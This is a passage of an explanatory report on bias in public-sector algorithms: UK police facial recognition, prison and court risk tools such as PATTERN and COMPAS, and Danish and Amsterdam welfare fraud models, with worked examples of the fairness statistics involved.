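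Poor images may therefore push police towards low thresholds, where the differences between groups are largest in absolute terms. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the *Summary* states that, at the operational setting, over 99% of searches for a person in the gallery find that person. In the NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. CaraComp reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, which is hard to reconcile with the stricter setting of 2024.

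For comparison, the BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* gives a rate of only 2% for Police Scotland. The Scottish figure may count only candidates that an operator accepted, in which case operators do not accept most of the names the software suggests.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had not known about the bias either. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

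### Human review

The Home Office's main defence is that no algorithm makes the final decision. An operator and an investigating officer must examine a match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. After the NPL's findings, police reissued their guidance on these checks. The NPL did not test whether the checks remove the bias.

An officer who agrees that the two faces look alike adds little new information. The software has already picked the most similar faces from 19 million photographs, so a wrong candidate at the top of the list may closely resemble the suspect. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as an alibi or the suspect's height, is much more useful.

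American cases show what can happen without it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in which police treated candidate matches as sufficient grounds instead of as leads to investigate. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using facial recognition in a public lewdness case. Williams told The Chief that police were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2 (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*).

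British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025, according to the NPCC documents. But nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and a mistake can do harm without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a live facial recognition camera in London misidentified him.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches of photographs after a crime, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Its November 2026 report found that the checks sometimes failed. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", as Bot Mutiny quotes the report. Others did too little to confirm a match before acting on it, which led to "inappropriate investigative action" in a small number of cases. The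 inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to false matches.

Forces do not always record their searches, according to CaraComp, so an innocent person may become a suspect with no record of why. The missing records also make mistakes harder to count. After auditing a sample of forces, the ICO concluded in August 2026 that data protection compliance "remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer.

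Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to check images against the PND before closing an investigation. More searches should solve more crimes, but each search also compares everyone in the gallery with another suspect. If the error rate stays the same, doubling the number of searches for people who are not in the gallery will double the number of false matches.

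### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested it with the same volunteers and gallery. The NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at any threshold between 3052 and 3981, the software put the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and returned nobody in the other 3,914 searches. Idemia's thresholds are on a different scale from Cognitec's.

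Some differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold low enough for an overall false positive rate of 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41, but it did not differ significantly by ethnicity or sex. At a threshold so high that the software missed 5% of the people in the gallery, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

This is a great improvement, and it shows that the old software's large differences between groups are avoidable on good photographs. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", but the test can't establish that much because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If the software wrongly matched 3% of Black women to someone else in a gallery like this, a group of 60 would include none of those women about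 16% of the time.

The real gallery is also about 105 times as large as the test gallery. If the underlying false positive rate in the test was 0.02%, the NPL would have expected less than one false match in 3,914 searches and could easily have seen none. With 105 times as many photographs of a similar mix, the rate would be about 2%. Police could compensate by raising the threshold. They have some room to do this because a wide range of thresholds gave perfect results in the test, but blurred probe images will reduce that room.

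The NPL counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, but a small test can miss real differences. For example, at a threshold of 0.85, the old Cognitec software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, a difference too small to be significant in this test. A trial on real police images, with results for each group at the threshold police will use, would be more informative.

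The Home Office expected to begin this operational testing in early 2026. In November it announced that forces would be able to introduce the algorithm from 2027.

### The proposed law

The UK has no single law on police use of facial recognition, and the inspectorate found that this makes it harder for forces to know the legal basis for a search and the safeguards the public needs. On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the government announced plans for such a law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing regulators.

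Under the plans, independent experts would have to test the technology for bias by age, sex and race. A legal code of practice would set standards for all forces. In extreme cases, the oversight body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

These powers could matter more than the testing requirement. The NPL's tests were already independent. In 2024 police chiefs responded to the results within weeks, but no outside body could stop them from reversing the change a month later. A regulator that had known about the bias and the new threshold could at least have asked them to justify the reversal. To prevent a repeat, the code would need to cover the choice of threshold as well as algorithm.

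The announcement does less to address whom police search for. Under its promised rule, facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate", which is explained as using it only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area. That describes live cameras, not searches of old photographs. Bias tests would not reveal unequal searching, because an algorithm can pass them regardless of whom the police look for. To detect it, regulators would need records of the probe images, broken down by group.

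*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plans but lists many gaps. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the law and which it will leave to the code, who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced when he wrote on 17 November.

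## Prison and reoffending risk tools validated on the majority

Courts and prisons use risk tools to estimate how likely someone is to offend again. The scores influence bail, security levels and release dates. Developers build these tools from the records of some past defendants or prisoners and test them on the records of others. If most of those people belong to one group, a tool can perform well overall even if it predicts poorly for everyone else.

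### How the points add up

PATTERN, which American federal prisons have used since 2020, draws on 15 items such as age, past offences and behaviour in prison. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the total puts the prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Men and women have separate scales, both for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. The scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives these results on the general scales for a man and a woman with the same record:

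| Item | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 to 29 | 28 | 24 |
| 7 to 9 criminal history points | 24 | 24 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −6 |
| No need for drug treatment | −6 | −9 |
| Total | 44 | 33 |
| Category | Medium | Low |

Neither has a history of violence, escapes or breaking prison rules, and neither has completed a prison programme. Completing four programmes would take 9 points off the man's score and move him into the low category. Turning 41 would take off 14 points and also move him into the low category.

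A prisoner's risk category affects how soon they can leave. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn 15, a difference of about two months a year. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

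### What validation can hide

To validate a tool, researchers score people whose records the developers did not use, wait a few years, and compare the scores with what happened. Suppose they do this with 900 prisoners from a majority and 100 from a minority:

| Group | High scorers who reoffended | Low scorers who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 180 of 300 (60%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Minority | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
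| Everyone | 192 of 340 (56%) | 168 of 660 (25%) |

The tool is useless for the minority, because their high and low scorers reoffend equally often. It still seems to work overall, because high scorers as a whole reoffend more than twice as often as low scorers. Separate results would reveal the problem, but imprecisely. With only 40 high scorers in the minority, a measured reoffending rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 44%.

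### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged the prison service's use of five tools, arguing that their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people and that no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) describes them:

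| Tool | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Psychopathy, and also the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Risk of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender | Risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

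Officials had considered scores from some of these tools when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

The main expert evidence came from Stephen Hart, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University. He testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people, who differed culturally from the people on whom researchers had tested them. But he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or severe. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous prisoners, but Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that all five tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight.

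Nobody had shown whether the tools were right or wrong about Indigenous prisoners, so the case depended on who had to prove what.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that this duty covers the results of risk tools, because the law applies to "any information" and a finding that someone is likely to reoffend is information about that person. They rejected the government's argument that the law only required proper record-keeping, which would have let the service comply by correctly recording the score from a worthless test. The government had also defended the tools as more objective than a psychologist's opinion, because researchers could validate them scientifically. The majority considered this all the more reason to require the service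 to check the tools' accuracy.

Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check whether the tools were accurate, not that they gave false results. The service had known of the concerns since 2000, when Ewert filed his first complaint. It had promised to get an outside opinion but never did. Research would have been difficult but feasible, and the service had already studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. The court's majority added that an inaccurate tool might also underestimate risk, which would endanger the public.

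Ewert's constitutional claims failed because they did require proof about the tools themselves. To show that the tools deprived him of liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. Hart's uncertainty was not enough, since even a fairly biased tool could predict something. His equality claim failed because the evidence did not show that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. All nine judges agreed on these points.

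Two judges dissented on the duty of accuracy. They shared the concern about the service's inaction but thought the law covered only record-keeping and that Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead.

The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had broken the law, and said that it must at least research the tools if it wanted to keep using them for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the findings, it might have to change how it used them or stop. But the declaration did not cancel any decision about Ewert, and the court did not restore the trial judge's ban on using the scores in his case. Ewert later wrote about the case in a book chapter whose subtitle includes "the fallacy of division", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part.

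### Canada's security scale after the ruling

Four years later, the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) reported much the same problem with the Custody Rating Scale, which was not part of the case but helps to set every new federal prisoner's security level. The scale's developers had used a sample of men more than 30 years earlier. The prison service had last validated it in 2012, and had never validated it for Black prisoners. In 2014 the service had examined a version with different weights for women, but did not adopt it.

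The scale gives extra weight to age at sentencing, age at first admission to a federal prison and number of past convictions. Indigenous and Black prisoners are younger on average when they arrive, so they tend to score higher. Between April 2018 and December 2021, Indigenous and Black men made up 37% of the men admitted but 51% of those officials first placed in maximum security. Indigenous women made up 39% of the women admitted and 69% of those placed in maximum security.

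These gaps may reflect differences in actual risk between groups rather than bias in the scale. Youth, for example, strongly predicts misconduct in prison. But without a recent validation for each group, nobody can tell how much of each gap is justified. A mistake can have serious consequences, because prisoners who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

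The prison service agreed to review the scale with outside experts. It was also working with universities and Indigenous peoples on a new risk assessment process.

### PATTERN's errors by ethnic group

US law requires regular checks of PATTERN, so much more is known about its errors. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, examined 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. It calculated the scores they would have received and checked whether they were arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years. The AUC was about 0.78 for both men and women on the general scale, so the tool ranks people fairly well overall.

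The table gives the results for men on the general scale, with medium and high scores counted as a prediction of reoffending. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffended. The last column compares each group with white men who had the same score.

| Group | Reoffended | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate | Difference from white men with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
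| White | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 66% | 23% | 39% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72% | 83% | 41% | 25% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 28% | 67% | 12% | 37% | 9.3 points lower |

PATTERN overpredicts reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian men compared with white men, and underpredicts it for Native American men. More than half of the Native American men it classified as minimum or low risk reoffended.

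The pattern for women is similar. Compared with white women who had the same score, Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend, Hispanic women 4.4 points less likely and Native American women 11.1 points more likely. In the institute's figures, Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% compared with 34%), yet a slightly larger share of them had medium or high scores (21% compared with 20%).

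Separate scales for men and women do not ensure that the tool finds most of the women who reoffend. On the general scale, it missed 64% of them, compared with 30% of the men who reoffended. Its false positive rate was correspondingly lower for women, at 11% compared with 29% for men.

The violent scale errs in the opposite direction for Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence. Anyone claiming that PATTERN is too harsh or too lenient on a group therefore has to specify the outcome.

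The government has corrected some mistakes without fixing these differences. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that an NPR investigation had found errors that put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. The Justice Department introduced a corrected version of the tool that year and moved the thresholds, which reduced the gap between ethnic groups' risk categories. But overprediction for Black men and women was slightly worse in the 2019 data than in the previous year's. In January 2026, GAO reported that this version was still the latest and that the institute had published no validation since August 2024. Officials were still looking for a solution.

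### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool used in some American courts, scores defendants from 1 to 10 by ranking them against a norm group of other offenders. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the next two years. Among people who were not arrested again, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among people who were arrested again, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had scored below 5.

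Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score indicated a similar likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Of the people who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica had measured how many of the people who did not reoffend were flagged, whereas Northpointe measured how many of the flagged people reoffended.

The argument was mostly about Black and white defendants, but the same data revealed problems for smaller groups. Women were about a fifth of the sample. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating. A judge who reads "high risk" the same way for both will overestimate the women's risk. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton reached a similar conclusion in *The Sexist Algorithm* (2019). In *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), she found that COMPAS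 overpredicted reoffending for Hispanic defendants, who made up about 9% of the sample.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides' figures could be correct because the two measures of fairness usually conflict when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula that connects them:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

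Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (its precision), and it flags 70% of the people who reoffend (its detection rate). In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. For its precision to be 60%, it must also flag about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 47%. In group B, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 210 of them, so it must also flag 140 of the 700 who do not, or 20%.

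Improving the questionnaire cannot remove this gap in false positive rates if precision and detection stay equal between the groups at those levels. A developer can equalise the false positive rates, for instance by setting separate thresholds, but then precision or detection will differ between the groups. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool makes no false positives (or, trivially, if it detects no reoffenders).

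The result does not make a large gap unavoidable. If precision rose to 90% in both groups with the same detection rate, the false positive rates would fall to about 8% and 3%. It also does not determine which measure matters most. A person who would not have reoffended may care most about the false positive rate, while a judge acting on a score needs to know what that score means.

The impossibility result also does not show that any particular tool is fair. The National Institute of Justice cites it and concentrates on whether the same score means the same thing in each group. PATTERN fails that test too. Differing base rates explain only part of its gap in false positives between Black and white men. If precision and detection were both 70% for each group, the formula would give false positive rates of 30% for Black men and 23% for white men, a gap of 7 points, but the actual gap is 22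 points. The rest arises because the tool flags Black men more readily, and a smaller share of those it flags reoffend.

Different rearrest rates explain much of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's sample, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If 60% of the people flagged in each group were rearrested, and the tool flagged 62% of those who were rearrested, the false positive rates would be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a mistake in building the sample had inflated the rearrest rates, though it barely affected the false positive rates.

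### Arrests and offences

All of these comparisons treat an arrest as if it were an offence. Police leave many crimes unsolved, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. If they watch one group more closely, its members will seem to reoffend more often.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 30%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will give the second group higher scores, and validating it against the same flawed records will not reveal the error, as with the chest X-ray labels.

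If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, PATTERN overpredicts their actual offending by even more than the official figures show. This difference in policing may also explain some of the extra arrests behind the finding that the violent scale underpredicts for Black men. Arrest records may be a better guide to serious violence than to minor offences, for which officers have more choice about whether to arrest, but they are imperfect for both.

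The prison bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on new convictions, which would exclude many unfounded arrests. It would still miss offenders whom police never caught and depend on whom police chose to arrest, because a conviction normally starts with an arrest. GAO reported in 2026 that it was too soon to know whether officials could collect and use the data.

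### Are people any better?

Without a risk tool, a judge or prison official still has to estimate the risk, and may do it worse. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave online volunteers short descriptions of Broward County defendants that did not mention race. The pooled guesses of 20 people were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the volunteers wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants. This gap arose without the algorithm because past offences and age still differed between the groups.

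The volunteers learned after each case whether they had been right, an advantage that judges lack. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found that algorithms did better than people when the volunteers got no such feedback, and also when both had more detailed information. These conditions are closer to those in court, although online volunteers are not judges.

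Staff in Canadian prisons can override the Custody Rating Scale, which recommends a security level for each prisoner. The Auditor General of Canada found that they did so in 30% of assessments. When the scale recommended minimum security, staff chose a higher level for 46% of Indigenous men, compared with 33% of non-Indigenous prisoners. For women, the figures were 53% and 27%. Human judgement therefore added to the disadvantage of Indigenous prisoners but reduced that of Black prisoners, for whom most overrides lowered the security level. Staff may have had good reasons that the scale did not capture. But in 20 files on Indigenous prisoners whom staff had moved to a higher level, auditors found no sign that anyone had considered whether culturally appropriate options could reduce the risk, although the rules required this.

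This evidence is a reason to compare tools with the officials they would replace rather than with perfect prediction. The tools still need to be validated on Indigenous prisoners, because a tool that outperforms officials on average could do worse than they do for that group.

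## Welfare fraud models that flag unusual households

Many countries pay extra benefits to single parents and single pensioners. Some claimants live with a partner, and others get too much because of an honest mistake. Agencies can't investigate everyone, so some use models to choose whom to check. When a model flags someone, that does not by itself stop their payments, but it can start an intrusive investigation. In Amsterdam, investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced.

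### Two designs

One type of fraud model is a classifier trained on past investigations. It learns which characteristics were more common among people found to have broken the rules, so its scores depend on whom investigators chose to check. Suppose a group makes up 10% of claimants, and 2% of claimants in every group commit fraud. Investigators check 1,000 members of this group and 1,000 other people, and find 20 frauds in each set. Half of the known frauds come from a tenth of the claimants. A model that compares known frauds with claimants in general will rate the group's members as nine times as risky as everyone else, although the true risk is the same.

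The other design is an anomaly detector, which looks for departures from the usual pattern, as some chest X-ray models do. One common type, the isolation forest, picks an input at random, such as the number of people in a home, and splits the claimants at a random value. It keeps splitting until each person is alone, then repeats the process many times. Someone who shares a two-room flat with 19 others ends up alone after a few splits, while someone in an ordinary household takes many. The usual score is

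score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

where h is the person's average number of splits and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 people. A person who takes four splits scores 0.76, and one who takes 10.2 scores 0.5. The calculation includes no information about fraud, so the score measures only how unusual someone is.

### Why rarity is weak evidence

Suppose 100,000 people claim a supplement for single people, and 3% of them secretly live with a partner. An unusual household is twice as common among these 3,000 people (4%) as among the 97,000 honest claimants (2%). A model that flags every unusual household then flags

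3,000 × 4% = 120 dishonest claimants

97,000 × 2% = 1,940 honest claimants

Only about 6% of the people it flags are dishonest, and it misses 2,880 of the 3,000 it was meant to find.

Making the criterion stricter does not necessarily help. If the model flags only households that are ten times rarer in both groups, it finds 12 dishonest and 194 honest claimants, so the dishonest share of those flagged is still 6%. That share depends on how much more common the household is among dishonest claimants than among honest ones, which cannot be determined from rarity alone. Unusual households can even be more common among honest claimants. For example, a couple who want to hide their relationship can register at two addresses, so that each seems to live in an ordinary one-person household.

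### Denmark's "Really Single" model

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) pays out many of Denmark's benefits. It combines government records on claimants' families, homes, incomes and travel, and its models use them to produce a list of people to investigate. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reports that the agency had up to 60 algorithms in 2019, for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International obtained partly blacked-out documents on four:

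| Model | Benefit | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Employment | Maternity pay | Classifier trained on about 30 known cases |
| Unusual Sickness Absence | Sick pay | Anomaly detector |
| Really Single | Supplements for single parents and pensioners | Anomaly detector (isolation forest) |
| Model Abroad | Mainly pensions and child benefits | Classifier |

Really Single flags claimants who may have a partner. Its inputs include income, marital status, past partners, time spent in the area, and the size and number of rooms of the home. The housing inputs appear to have a large effect on the result, so the model is likely to flag people who live alone in a large home or share a small one with many others. UDK officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat.

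Such a norm fits some groups better than others. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study which found that 3% of older people in Denmark's ethnic Danish majority lived with their children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of Arab elders, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. If a model flagged everyone in such a household, honest pensioners from Pakistan would be wrongly flagged at almost 14 times the rate of honest pensioners from the majority. Really Single combines several inputs, so its actual gap could be much smaller.

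Poverty can also look suspicious. According to the documents, the income input helps find people who earn so little that they probably could not manage alone. A hidden partner would explain how they cope, but so would debt, help from relatives or living very frugally.

UDK told Amnesty International that 54% of the cases its control unit opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. The other 46% were not, a far higher share than selecting by rarity alone found in the example. If 3% of all claimants were receiving the wrong amount, random checks would have found a problem about one-fifteenth as often. But staff chose which cases to open, so their judgement may explain part of this success, and the figure is not broken down by group. Amnesty International concludes that the agency must ensure false positives "do not occur", but no method of choosing cases could meet that standard, including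 neighbours' tip-offs or random selection.

The 46% also depends on what counts as living together. Under UDK's guidelines, which set no fixed boundary, people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship or intending to marry. People in unusual households can therefore be more likely both to be flagged and to have an investigator confirm the flag. In one case, a municipality asked a man to declare himself separated because his wife of 46 years had moved to a nursing home. He had to sign a letter saying they were still married. Amnesty International does not show that an algorithm selected him, but the case illustrates how a rule based on typical couples can misclassify those who live apart because of disability.

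### Foreign ties

Model Abroad estimates how strongly a claimant is tied to other countries, to find people who may have emigrated without telling the agency. Its inputs include citizenship, border crossings, property and bank accounts. It measures ties relative to those of other claimants, so the majority again sets the norm. The documents describe selecting people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), then choosing those with the most unusual living conditions. An immigrant who lives with extended family can therefore meet both criteria.

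One official argued that foreign citizens have more reason than Danes to leave when they retire, because they have family elsewhere. This is statistical discrimination, as in the Finnish credit case.

The agency replied that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and that the model selects only people with weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties to another country. It said citizenship has a low weight and alone can never produce more than a weak tie. If so, foreign citizenship alone cannot get someone flagged, but it can still be the reason the model flags one of two people whose records are otherwise the same. Amnesty International considers any use of citizenship here discriminatory, and says the agency could check where people pay tax instead.

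### What has happened since

UDK rejected the finding that its models had discrimination built into them, but gave no detailed explanation. It also refused a joint audit, partly because fraudsters might learn how to avoid detection. When Amnesty International asked for results by demographic group, the agency said it did not hold demographic data and that new risk results overwrote the old ones. Secrecy about the weights may be justified, but publishing error rates for broad groups would give fraudsters little help. Without these rates, Amnesty International could show a risk of discrimination but not measure it.

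No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether the models discriminate. *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025), a decision by Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, concerns access to documents about six of the agency's control tools that use AI. The agency's data unit still supplied 33% of the 20,123 cases that municipalities handled in 2025, according to *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, a survey by KL, the Danish municipalities' association. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments. It wants public bodies to stop at once instead of waiting for a law, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026).

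### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave outsiders far more access. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess.

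Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, describes the model's design. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, but not sex, nationality or age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each input changed the score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Employees then checked each flag, investigated and made the final decision, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the system.

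The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
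| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch citizens worse by the last measure but better by the others. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

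The city's choice has a weakness, because wrongly flagging an equal share of each group can still put a heavier burden on honest applicants in one of them. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53% of Dutch citizens and 40% of others in these data had applications that did not need investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, its false positive rate would still have been about 26% for Dutch citizens and 35% for the others.

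The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The correction and the pilot

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigation. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion.

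In testing, the correction almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationalities, and in internal tests the model's accuracy was 20% above the caseworkers'. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the difference in how often a flag was wrong for Dutch and non-Dutch people. Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a statement from Denmark's data ethics council, describes this as a general problem in which reducing one kind of bias can strengthen another.

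In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports also found more wrongful flags among applicants with children, a group the city had not examined.

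The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no direct comparison for the same applications.

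In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the correction failed in use

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the scores were calibrated for a population in which half of the applications need investigation. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% need it, the same evidence gives odds of

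1.27 × (7 ÷ 93) ≈ 0.096

or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The true share is unknown, since caseworkers miss some cases, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it does not explain why the bias reversed. One possibility is that the applicants changed. Nationality was not an input, so reweighting could affect the bias by nationality only through the other inputs. Suppose that 30% of honest non-Western applicants have many past addresses and 10% have claimed before, compared with 10% and 20% of honest Western applicants, and that nobody has both characteristics. A model that flags everyone with many addresses wrongly flags 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. After reweighting,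 it flags half of the people with many addresses and everyone who has claimed before, so it wrongly flags 25% of each group. If the share of honest non-Western applicants with many addresses later falls to 20%, the model wrongly flags 20% of honest non-Western applicants but still 25% of honest Western applicants, because the correction is too strong for the new applicants.

The test results may also have been partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag either sex.

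The labels were also unreliable because, as the city admitted, deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective. Investigators in the pilot may therefore have applied a different standard from those whose decisions trained the model. Nobody has established how much each of these causes contributed.

### Whether the city should have tried

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The threshold was easy to change, and the model only had to be fairer than the caseworkers, who were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to the old process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

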